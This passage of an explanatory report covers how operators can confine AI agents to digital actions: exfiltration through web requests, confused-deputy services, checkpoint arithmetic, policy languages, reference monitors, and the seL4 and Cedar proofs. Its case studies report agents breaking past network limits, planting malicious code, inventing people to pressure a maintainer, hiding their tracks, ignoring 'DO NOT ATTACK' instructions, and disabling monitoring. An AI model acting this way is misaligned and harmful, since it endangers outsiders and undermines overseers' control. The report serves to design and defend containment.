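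Many programs need software packages written by others, so operators often let a sandbox fetch them from one approved server. That server has its own network connections, and if its protection fails, the AI system can use those connections too. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models under test, which were only permitted network access to install packages through an internal server, had found a way past that limit to the open internet. According to the report, the models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

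Once a system can send email and make payments, the guarantee depends partly on what people do. A list of permitted recipients limits whom the system can contact directly, but any recipient can forward a message. A spending limit is more reliable because the payment service can enforce it regardless of what anyone believes, although £25 is enough to hire someone for an errand through a hiring platform.

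If the system has access to the open internet, the graph rules out very little, because its arrows lead to every public website and everyone who reads one. The operator can still say that the system has no authorised connection to a given machine, but whether the system can reach that machine depends on how well someone else has protected it.

### What a web request sends out

Browsing sends messages as well as retrieving pages, though people often treat it as a form of reading, and so as a safer permission than sending email. To fetch a page, a browser must send a request to whoever runs the site. The request contains the address of the page and usually some details of the browser and the network it came from. A search request also contains the search terms. If the assistant looks up a fault code together with the name of a pumping station, the search company learns that the station may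 have a faulty pump.

Websites routinely put extra text in the address, such as a product number or the contents of a form, and the receiving server can record all of it. A system that can choose which addresses to request can therefore send information out, a little at a time, without using an explicit send function. It might do so by accident, for example by pasting a confidential sentence into a translation site.

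A request can also change something on the system that receives it. By convention, a simple request for a page should have no side effects, but websites can break this convention. Some links in emails confirm a booking or approve an expense as soon as anyone opens them. An assistant that follows every link to summarise a message may approve the expense in the process.

An operator who wants an assistant to read web pages without being able to send information out can give it saved copies of the pages it needs. Somebody has to refresh the copies as they go out of date. Limiting access to a list of approved sites is a compromise, since the system can still send information, but only to those sites and anyone they share it with.

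### Services with more authority than the system

A system that lacks permission to do something may still get it done by asking a service that has permission. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, because the service (the deputy) mistakenly uses its own authority for a system that lacks it.

ASD's ACSC gives an example of an AI agent acting as a confused deputy. A firm lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad access to change files on company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own access, not the employee's, determines what it can do.

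Under a digital-only restriction, the roles are more often the other way round, with the AI system as the caller and an ordinary service as the deputy. In the utility's plan to automate valve movements, the work-order software would log in to the control network with its own password. The control network would receive a permitted request from a trusted program, with no sign that the order came from an assistant that may not command valves. Because the work-order software issues the command, the assistant's effect would be indirect, and the utility would not have broken its rule.

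When drawing the graph, an operator should therefore give each service all the arrows that its own permissions allow, even if the AI system's account has far fewer. The operator can remove an arrow only if the service always checks the rights of whoever made the original request. The problem may not show up in the logs afterwards. In the purchasing example, the agencies point out that the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the records look legitimate and people take longer to notice.

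### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

The best evidence of what agents may do with an open connection comes from an AISI test. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes what they found.

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, giving each agent a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear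 that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

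In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. AISI had set up the runs as separate tests, but the internet connected them in a way that few people would have thought to include in a graph of the test.

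People stopped the most serious actions. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert, and staff ended every run within an hour. The investigation found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

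No agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's own systems throughout, and everything that went wrong happened through the connection that AISI had allowed. A report that a system did not escape is therefore poor evidence that outsiders were safe from it, because the system may have been able to harm them without escaping.

The graph concerns what a connection makes possible, and 10 runs are enough to show that. They do not show how often an ordinary assistant would behave like this. The agents had orders to attack something, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, though agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. An assistant that summarises pump readings has much less reason to deceive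 a stranger.

Telling the agents not to attack outsiders would have helped, but it would not have made attacks impossible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious case in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued. When they added 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 carried on attacking in every trial. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in 3 of 25. An operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might work better, but even a much lower rate would not guarantee that attacks cannot happen. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government's cyber security agency published in November, also cautions against relying on prompts alone.

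AISI drew the same conclusion about its own tests, writing in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026). It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring of each test.

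### The arithmetic of checkpoints

Where people and programs can refuse a request, it is tempting to add up their vigilance and conclude that almost nothing gets through. Suppose that a supervisor approves each of the assistant's work orders, a technician reads it again before acting, and each of them catches 90% of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that the technician is no more likely to miss an order just because the supervisor missed it, the share of faulty orders that passes both is

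0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. That sounds reassuring until one asks how many faulty orders there are. The chance that at least one of n gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

and for 500 faulty orders this is about 99%. On average, five of them would get through.

An ordinary office could produce 500 faulty orders without any bad intent. If the assistant raises 40 orders a day and 5% are faulty, this takes 250 days, roughly a working year. Adding a third independent check of the same quality would cut the chance that at least one faulty order passes every check from 99% to 39%. Getting it below 1% would take five checks, and no utility would have five people read every order.

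The real risk is usually higher, because checks often fail for the same reason. The supervisor and the technician may both rely on the assistant's own summary of the sensor data. If that summary is wrong but convincing, an order that fooled the supervisor has a good chance of fooling the technician too. The correct calculation therefore multiplies the chance that the supervisor misses a faulty order by the chance that the technician misses it given that the supervisor has. If the technician misses half of the faulty orders that the supervisor missed, 5% get through instead of 1%.

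| Faulty orders | Chance that at least one passes, independent checks | Chance that at least one passes, when the technician misses half of what the supervisor missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | Practically certain |

An automated monitor can fail for the same reason as the system it watches. After its four incidents, Anthropic tested whether various monitors would have caught them. One type, which read the model's written reasoning after the event to look for dangerous behaviour, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had mistakenly reasoned that the targets were simulated, and this reasoning misled the monitor too. Monitors that blocked actions live reliably caught such behaviour, as did the cyber filters in the three main incidents.

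The solution is to give each checker different information, which may do more good than adding another approver. A technician who looks at the original pressure readings, or phones the control room, may catch a bad order that many people reading the same summary would approve.

The arithmetic also points to a cheaper remedy, which is to cut the number of attempts. The figure of 99% assumes that the assistant can make 500 faulty requests and that nothing happens after each refusal. If the utility suspends the assistant after three refusals, a faulty order can get through only if it does so before the third. With the independent checks, the chance of that is

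1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. An assistant that raised two faulty orders a day would be out of action by the second afternoon, which is inconvenient but probably right. To keep the rule workable, the utility should count only refusals for a reason that matters, since a supervisor may also send an order back because the street name is misspelt.

A limit on the rate of requests works differently, by giving people time to notice errors. If the assistant may raise only ten orders a day, 500 faulty ones take at least 50 days instead of an afternoon. The chance that one eventually passes falls only if somebody uses the extra time, which people usually can. A supervisor with ten orders to read will catch a larger share of the faulty ones than a supervisor with 300, and over 50 days someone may ask why so many orders are wrong.

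The attempts may also not be independent. A consistent reviewer will refuse the same bad request all 500 times a system sends it, so the formula overstates the danger in that case. It understates the danger if the system learns from each refusal and changes its approach. The agent in AISI's most serious case changed its approach when somebody challenged its code in public. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

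A limit on one account would not have counted those attempts together. The utility should therefore count refusals across all the assistant's tools. If a supervisor rejects a work order and the assistant then emails the crew with the same request, the email should count as a second attempt.

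## Writing the restriction as a checkable rule

Once an operator knows which routes it wants to close, it has to write a rule that software can apply to each request the AI system makes. This is hard because the outcomes people care about, such as a pump that keeps running at the right speed, usually occur several steps after anything the software can check.

### Effects, actions and interfaces

An operator can write the rule about any of three things:

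- An effect rule forbids an outcome: the assistant causes no physical change.
- An action rule forbids a kind of act: the assistant never orders equipment to move.
- An interface rule lists what the system may send: the assistant may call only these tools, with these values.

Suppose the invented water utility's assistant emails the control room to ask that pump 3 run at 40% power. Whether the email breaks the effect rule depends on whether an operator later slows the pump, and whether they would have done so anyway. The software has to pass or block the email before anyone knows either fact. An investigator who has the logs and can talk to the operator can still apply the effect rule afterwards.

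The action rule can be checked earlier, but only by interpreting the email. A request to a colleague may or may not count as an order to equipment, and a remark that pump 3 "seems to be running fast" could have the same result without being a request. A person can usually judge such cases, but software would need another AI model to do so, and that model would sometimes be wrong.

The interface rule only requires checking whether the control room's address is on the list of permitted recipients. The check needs only the call and the list, and it gives the same answer every time. But the rule doesn't refer to pumps. It is a proxy for the effect rule, and it is only as reliable as the operator's graph of routes. If the control room is not on the list, the rule will block even a harmless question sent there, and it will allow a harmful request to any listed recipient.

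The utility therefore needs all three rules. The effect rule records what the utility wants, the action rule tells staff what to report, and the interface rule goes into the software. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains the danger of keeping only access rules. Such rules describe a mechanism, so they offer no guidance when the mechanism proves inadequate, and people can obey them while defeating their purpose.

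### The strongest version

Computer scientists can write an effect rule precisely using noninterference, the central idea of *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). Goguen and Meseguer wanted to separate what a secure system must achieve from how it achieves it. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see.

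To apply this to the utility, treat the pumps and valves as the second group. Let w be a history, meaning a list of who did what, in order. Let purge(w) be the same history without the assistant's actions, and let out(w, p) be what a pump or valve p is doing at the end of w. The assistant does not interfere with the equipment if

out(w, p) = out(purge(w), p)

for every possible history w and every p. In other words, take any day at the waterworks, delete everything the assistant did and run the day again. Every valve must end up in the same position.

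The answer depends on whether we model people as outside users or as part of the system. If the control-room operator is an outside user, the operator's command to slow pump 3 is an entry in the history. Deleting the assistant's email leaves that command in place, so the pump slows in both versions and the assistant passes. If the operator is part of the system and responds to incoming information, deleting the email also removes the reason for the command. The pump then keeps its speed in the version without the email, so the assistant fails.

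Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover systems that are partly or even entirely manual, so a model can legitimately place people inside or outside the system. Noninterference rules out direct actuation and any effect that passes only through software if people are outside, and also rules out the indirect physical effects that people produce if they are inside. Anyone who claims noninterference for an AI system should state which model they used, since readers can easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one.

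With people inside the model, any system whose answers people use must fail:

1. If people use the answers, then on at least one occasion an answer changes what somebody physically does.
2. Take the history up to that moment and delete the answer.
3. The person now does something else, so a physical output differs and the equation does not hold.

One such history is enough to fail the check, because the equation has to hold for every history. If an operator narrows the physical outputs to valves and pumps, an assistant that only drafts job advertisements might pass. An assistant that reports leaks will still fail, because its reports are meant to get somebody to turn a valve.

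Ordinary software has the same problem. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and nondeducability* give the example of a secret password. A login screen has to show whether the user typed the right password, so what it displays depends on the secret, and strict noninterference would rule out login screens. The notes conclude that a usable policy must specify which information may get out.

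### Influence through a named reviewer

Rushby's report develops a weaker requirement, in which one part of a system may influence another only through a named intermediary. His main example is an encryption device. Messages from the secure side must reach the network, but only through the encryption unit or a bypass that carries the address headers.

For the utility, the intermediary is a person who reviews work orders. Writing ⇝ for "may directly influence", the policy is

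assistant ⇝ reviewer ⇝ crew ⇝ valve

with no arrow from the assistant to the crew or the valve. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition cannot express this. Without an arrow from the assistant to the valve, it forbids all influence, including influence through the reviewer. With one, it permits influence that no reviewer has seen.

Rushby solves this by deleting fewer actions, an approach he takes from earlier work by Haigh and Young. A work order stays in the history if the reviewer acts after it and the crew acts after the reviewer. Otherwise the purge removes it, and the valve must end up in the same position with or without it. An assistant therefore breaks the rule if it sends an order straight to the crew and the crew acts on it, but not if the order goes through the reviewer.

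A system can satisfy this definition even when it releases an order the reviewer didn't approve. Suppose the assistant raises orders A and B, the reviewer approves only A, and the work-order software mistakenly releases both. Both orders came before the reviewer's action, so both stay in the history and the definition is satisfied. It requires the reviewer to act after order B, but not to read it. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. A written rule has to solve it by tying each approval to one particular order and requiring that the reviewer have enough information to refuse.

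### Six things a claim can limit

The wording of a rule also determines what its owner can claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims made in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One group of claims rests on the system being unable to do something. The table lists the six kinds of claim in this group, with shortened versions of the paper's examples and a gap that each kind would leave at the water utility.

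| Claim | Example | What it leaves open at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation-limited | The system cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment | A crew closes a valve because of the assistant's work order |
| Access-limited | It cannot connect to external databases or internet addresses | It opens a pump's control page on the internal network |
| Tool-use-limited | It can run only approved tools in its isolated environment | The approved email tool carries a request for almost anything |
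| Modality-limited | It handles only text, with no images, audio or video | A work order is text, and so is a program that controls a pump |
| Knowledge-limited | It cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside the approved knowledge base | The approved documents include the map of the pipe network |
| Goal-limited | It cannot start tasks or change parameters without a person's explicit instruction | A person gives a bad instruction, or the assistant misreads a good one |

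"Digital-only" is only an actuation-limited claim. An operator who also wants to claim limited access or limited tools has to write those limits down separately.

Lee and colleagues call the first four kinds control-based, because they depend on design choices outside the model, and the last two intrinsic, because they depend on the model itself. They likewise count a refusal that the model learned in training as intrinsic and a filter around the model as a control. Control-based claims are much easier for an operator to support, because an engineer can inspect a network connection, but nobody can list everything a capable model might deduce from a thousand approved documents.

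All six are claims about what the system can do, but a rule establishes only what it is allowed to do. Lee and colleagues expect the stronger claim, about ability, to be supported by evidence from inspecting the mechanism or from tests in which someone tries to defeat it.

Their scheme also includes claims that hold only under stated conditions, for instance that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. A related kind of claim requires the system to halt or hand over to a person when it leaves the range of conditions its operator has validated. Suspending the utility's assistant after three refusals would support such a claim.

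### Languages for writing the rules

Several research groups have designed languages that let an operator write interface rules for an agent and have software apply them. The languages differ in what a rule can refer to, when the software checks the rule and what happens to an action that no rule covers.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and a response. In its introductory example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so, the software asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, running a preset action or making the model reconsider. The software can apply a rule before an action, after the action's result comes back and when the agent finishes. A check can be any short program that reads the user's request and the agent's history, so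 a rule can take earlier actions into account.

One AgentSpec rule stops a household robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, which includes a houseplant but not a laptop. The rule's purpose is to prevent water damage, which is an effect, but the software only checks whether the target's name is on the list.

With hand-written rules, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs, stopped a household agent from completing any of the hazardous tasks in its tests, and kept a self-driving system within the law in every test scenario. The household agent's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so these figures mostly show that AgentSpec's rule language can express suitable rules.

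The results for rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote are a better guide to unforeseen hazards, because o1 worked from a small sample of cases, or from none for the self-driving system. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and about 71% of the household hazards, and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios. AgentSpec allows any action that triggers no rule, so an operator who wants an allow-list has to add a catch-all rule that stops every action not on the list.

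*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "send a message only to Alice". The software checks every call before it runs and applies prohibitions before permissions. If it blocks a call, it gives the agent an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

Writing a separate policy for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. This creates an obvious danger, because the text that the agent reads may be malicious. Progent therefore compares each revision with the policy in force. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

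A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Any other revision needs approval, which in the tests applied to only 6% of revisions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo tests and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB tests. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion.

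*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written policies, and that malicious text may cause the update step to relax those policies. The solver partly addresses the second objection by sending any relaxation for approval, but the protection then depends on how reliable the approver is. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent also does not cover harmful text output or mouse clicks on a screen, and that it cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

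That last limit is serious for a digital-only restriction. The success rates measure how often an outsider hijacks an agent. An assistant that misreads a sensor and raises a faulty work order is using a permission it should have, and a success rate of 1.0% doesn't show how often that happens.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the gap between approving an action and carrying it out. Its specification, EBL-Core, deals with one fully specified action at a time. The record of the action must fix who is acting, the operation, the target, every parameter, the declared effects and the scope of authority. If anyone later changes a value that matters, it becomes a different action and needs a new decision.

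Two policies apply to each action. The root policy holds constraints that nobody can override, and the operational policy may add requirements but not remove any. Each evidence requirement must be met with valid evidence, and evidence that is missing, expired, unknown or conflicting does not count. A positive decision can support a separate, single-use permission, but does not itself let the action run. The software checks the current conditions again when the permission is used.

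This deals with the two problems that naming a reviewer does not solve. Approval of order A cannot release order B, because the permission applies only to A. If a reviewer gives approval at nine to close a valve and the backup main fails at eleven, the approval no longer holds, provided the software checks the state of the backup main.

The evidence for EBL-Core is thin so far. Wu and colleagues built a small version for money transfers, and it gave the specified result in all 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. These tests show that the software follows the specification, but they did not involve a plant. Wu and colleagues write that the specification does not establish that the evidence is true, that equipment carries out the action faithfully or that no other path exists.

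In all three designs, a rule can refer to what the agent sends, and sometimes to what it has observed or to current conditions, but not to what the recipient will do next.

### A rule for the water utility

The invented utility could combine these ideas in a rule like the following.

```
PURPOSE
  No pump or valve changes because of the assistant unless
  the duty engineer has approved that exact change.

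DEFAULT
  Refuse every call that no line below allows.

ALLOW read_document   if the folder is manuals, maintenance
                      or reports
ALLOW read_sensors    if the source is the office copy
ALLOW run_code        if the sandbox has no network connection
ALLOW draft_report    if the report carries the label
                      "AI assistant"
ALLOW send_email      if every recipient is a maintenance planner
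                      and the email carries the label
                      and today's total stays within 20
ALLOW order_part      if the part is in the standard catalogue
                      and the supplier is on the approved list
                      and the delivery address is the depot
                      and the price is at most £500
                      and this month's total stays within £2,000
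ALLOW propose_order   if the form gives the valve or pump, the
                      action, the time and the sensor readings
                      and it has no free-text box
                      and today's total stays within 10

REVIEW
  Every proposed work order goes to the duty engineer, who sees
  the original readings, the streets affected and all other
  open orders on connected mains.
  Each approval applies to one order, can be used once and
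  expires after 24 hours.
  Any edit to the order, or any new fault or closure on a
  connected main, cancels the approval.

DOWNSTREAM
  A service that receives the assistant's output must keep the
  label on it and pass these conditions on to the next service.
  It must not turn the output into a command to equipment unless
  the duty engineer has approved that exact command.
  A service that cannot meet these requirements must not receive
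  the output.

STOP
  After three refusals on grounds of safety, across all tools,
  suspend the assistant until the duty engineer restores it.

CHANGES
  The assistant cannot edit this rule.
  A new permission needs a new graph and the approval of the
  control-room manager. Anyone on duty may remove a permission.
```

The rule does not list the web browser, so it is blocked by default, and staff have to save manuals in the document store. The email line excludes the control room so that the assistant cannot change the speed of pump 3 by sending a message there. This also means the assistant cannot warn the control room of a leak directly and has to rely on a planner to pass the warning on. The rule includes a monthly spending limit because, with only a £500 limit per order, the assistant could place twenty orders in a day.

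The assistant may propose a work order but may not issue one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help to run computer networks, recommends this separation. It describes each level of autonomy by three lists: the tools that only read, the tools that can change something, and the checks that an agent cannot bypass. Within the second list, it distinguishes drafting a change from applying it. The survey also finds that the evidence for agents is fairly strong where they read and diagnose but much less complete where they change configurations, which is a good reason for the utility's assistant to go no further than drafting.

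The downstream clause, the most unusual part of the rule, would stop the utility from letting its work-order software send the assistant's valve movements straight to the control network. The tool list alone would not catch that change. But software that checks the assistant's calls cannot detect what another program does later, so each receiving service has to apply the clause itself. The utility therefore needs the agreement of whoever runs that service, which for a supplier means a contract term. Writing the rule does not settle whether the utility can enforce it or prove compliance.

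The rule would still permit harmful requests. For example, the assistant could email a planner: "Please raise an order to close valve 14 this afternoon." The planner is a permitted recipient, and the email carries its label. But if the planner types the order under their own name, the label is lost and the order goes to the crew without the duty engineer's review. Every call complied with the rule's individual lines, yet the result defeats its stated purpose. The utility could ask planners to mark any order that the assistant suggested, but it would then depend on planners remembering to do so.

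The assistant could also order a £40 seal made of the wrong rubber for the pump. The seal is in the catalogue, the supplier is on the list and the price is far below the limit. A crew fits it, and it fails three months later. The utility could require the part number to match the pump's parts list, which would catch this mistake unless the list was out of date. An operator can keep adding conditions like this, and each one brings the interface rule a little closer to the effect it stands for.

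### Official wording

Governments have written rules and advice on the same problem, mostly in terms of actions. In December 2025 the US agency CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners to understand the technology, weigh whether each use is worth the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It doesn't tell them to keep AI out of their plants' control systems.

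The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, and they leave responsibility for safety with people. This is an action rule, and it needs interpretation because a model that recommends closing a valve to an operator who always agrees is effectively making the decision. The agencies also favour designs that push data out of the control network over designs that give an AI system lasting access into it. An engineer can check that advice against a wiring plan, so it is much closer to an interface rule. A plant could follow all of this guidance without a digital-only restriction, and a plant with such a restriction would still need the advice about data links.

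Commitments on nuclear weapons differ in which part of the process they reserve for people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the following month states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

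The statement by Biden and Xi is the narrowest because it covers only the decision. Under it, software could still assemble the warning on which a president bases that decision, even though RAND's team thought deceiving the decision-makers was one of the three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. The 2022 wording also covers the information behind the decision, but an officer who forwards a machine's assessment without being able to check it could count as a human in the loop.

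The utility's rule is more demanding in this respect, because it names the reviewer and lists what that person must see. Governments have reasons not to publish such details about nuclear command, and without those details another government has little to verify. A state could comply with the 2024 statement and still leave its president only a few minutes to respond to an alarm that no person had checked.

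## Enforcing the rule and proving that it holds

A written rule works only if something applies it to each request the AI system makes. An operator can put the rule in the system's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or can place a separate component between the system and everything it could act on. Computer security engineers chose the separate component more than fifty years ago, for reasons that also apply to AI agents.

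### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended one to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The study's main worry was the "malicious user", somebody who already had access and could write programs on the machine. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had full privileges, so a mistake in it could hand such a user control of everything. Nobody could check that much code. Anderson therefore wanted one small part to make all the decisions about access, and set three requirements for it:

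- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it, including those that the operating system makes.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure that it is correct.

An AI agent that runs code is much like Anderson's malicious user. It already has access to the system, it can write programs, and the operator cannot be certain what it will do. It can be a threat even without bad intentions, because a misleading email may be enough to redirect it.

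An instruction in the prompt meets none of the three requirements. Nothing forces the model to consult the instruction before each call, text that the model reads later can override it, and the model that applies it is too large and opaque to analyse. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* reaches the same conclusion and advises treating the model as an untrusted part of the system. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad requests, though not to zero, as the simulated attacks on a software maintainer showed.

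The requirement that every access go through the check is hard to meet. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with built-in checks on agents' tool calls, claimed that the checks covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. In July 2026 an automated count found 59 paths, of which 43 went through a check, and the paper withdrew its claim. The checks did cover every tool call, so the gaps were in other paths. Because even a system's builder can miscount its paths, an operator buying one should ask for a list of them.

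### The layers that can carry the rule

An operator can enforce a rule at several levels, from the wiring up to the individual tool call.

| Layer | What it can enforce | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No physical connection | No signal passes between the AI system's computers and the equipment | Nobody adds a cable, a modem or a wireless adapter, or carries files across on a memory stick |
| One-way network hardware | Data leaves the control network and nothing comes back through the device | Someone fitted it the right way round, and no other link runs beside it |
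| Isolated machine | Programs inside reach the outside only through channels that the operator provides | The processor and the isolating software have no exploitable flaw |
| Network filtering | The machine exchanges traffic only with listed addresses | The list is right, and the services at those addresses do not pass requests on |
| Tool permissions | Only the listed calls run, and only with permitted values | Every call goes through the check, and the values it checks are true |

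One-way network hardware usually has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so the receiving side has nothing to transmit with. The hypothetical water utility could install this hardware on its sensor link.

The layers at the top of the table require less trust in software, but they can apply only crude rules. Tool permissions can allow the purchase of a £40 seal and block that of a £4,000 pump, which removing a cable cannot do, but they depend on other layers to stop the assistant from bypassing them. The utility should therefore use the wiring to support its claim about valves, and use tool permissions to control spending and email.

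Isolated machines have a poor record of containing capable agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and audits which found that some had disabled monitoring or altered logs. The paper's design runs the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines, which the processor keeps separate from each other and from the computer's main operating system. The agent's machine connects only to the supervisor's machine, which checks each file and network request, holds the passwords and keeps the log. The checks still apply if the agent takes complete control of its own machine. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it has no passwords to use there.

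Network throughput in the prototype was 51–70% lower than with both parts in one machine. Abdollahi and colleagues have built and measured the design but have not proved it correct. The design depends on the processor, its built-in software and the supervisor all working properly, and it does not prevent an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use.

Commercial products now offer checks on tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one in March. Its gateway sits between the agent and its tools and refuses every call that no policy permits. It also hides from the agent any tool whose calls the policies would always refuse. The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, so an operator also needs a network filter that blocks every other route.

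The checker must also account for where each value comes from. In an AWS example, a discount rule uses the customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, and the order quantity, which the model supplies. The model can safely supply the quantity because the shop will send whatever quantity is in the call. But the model could state a price incorrectly, so if the utility's assistant supplies the price of a part, one that costs more than £500 could pass the £500 limit. The gateway should look up the price in the catalogue.

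### What seL4's proofs cover

Engineers have proved some of these components correct, mostly the small ones. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Its proofs form a chain, which seL4 sets out on its website:

1. The specification keeps programs apart. No program can change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without permission.
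2. The C code behaves exactly as the specification requires.
3. The machine code that runs on the processor behaves as the C code requires.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's machine code keeps programs apart. A computer has checked every step of the proof, though not every step is available for every type of processor. An operator could use seL4 to run an AI agent and its reference monitor on the same computer, with a proof that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor.

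seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions the chain depends on. The hardware has to work as described. About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards can, must be absent or work correctly. The operator also has to set the system up as the theorems require. If someone gives the agent's program write access to the monitor's memory, the agent can alter the monitor even though the theorems are still true.

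The record since then suggests that the proofs work, but that it matters which code and configurations they cover. The seL4 project reports that it has found no violations of the specification in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code, and defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, such as those for several processor cores or for virtual machines on Intel-type processors. An ordinary office server would probably use both, so knowing that a server runs on seL4 is not enough to establish that the proofs apply to it.

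### Cedar and its model

seL4 can keep the monitor safe from the agent, but it does not make the monitor's decisions correct. For that, the operator needs a policy language with a precise meaning. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe the open-source language that the AWS gateway uses. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids an action, according to who is asking and what they want to act on. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Cedar has no general loops, and policies cannot change anything. These limits are deliberate, because they allow a program to answer questions about every request that a policy could ever receive.

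The developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the model has these properties. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet good enough, so the developers test the program against the model instead. Every day they generate millions of random policies and requests and check that the program and the model give the same answer. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust program has 15,693.

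Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed another 21. One of the bugs was in an outside package that read internet addresses, the kind of detail a network rule depends on. Cedar's machine-checked proofs therefore apply to the model, while the evidence for the running program is extensive testing.

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, for example by referring to a misspelt field. Ignoring a permission is safe because the result is a refusal, but ignoring a prohibition silently removes the restriction. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes in advance, and an operator should never skip it.

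### A proof about one line of the utility's rule

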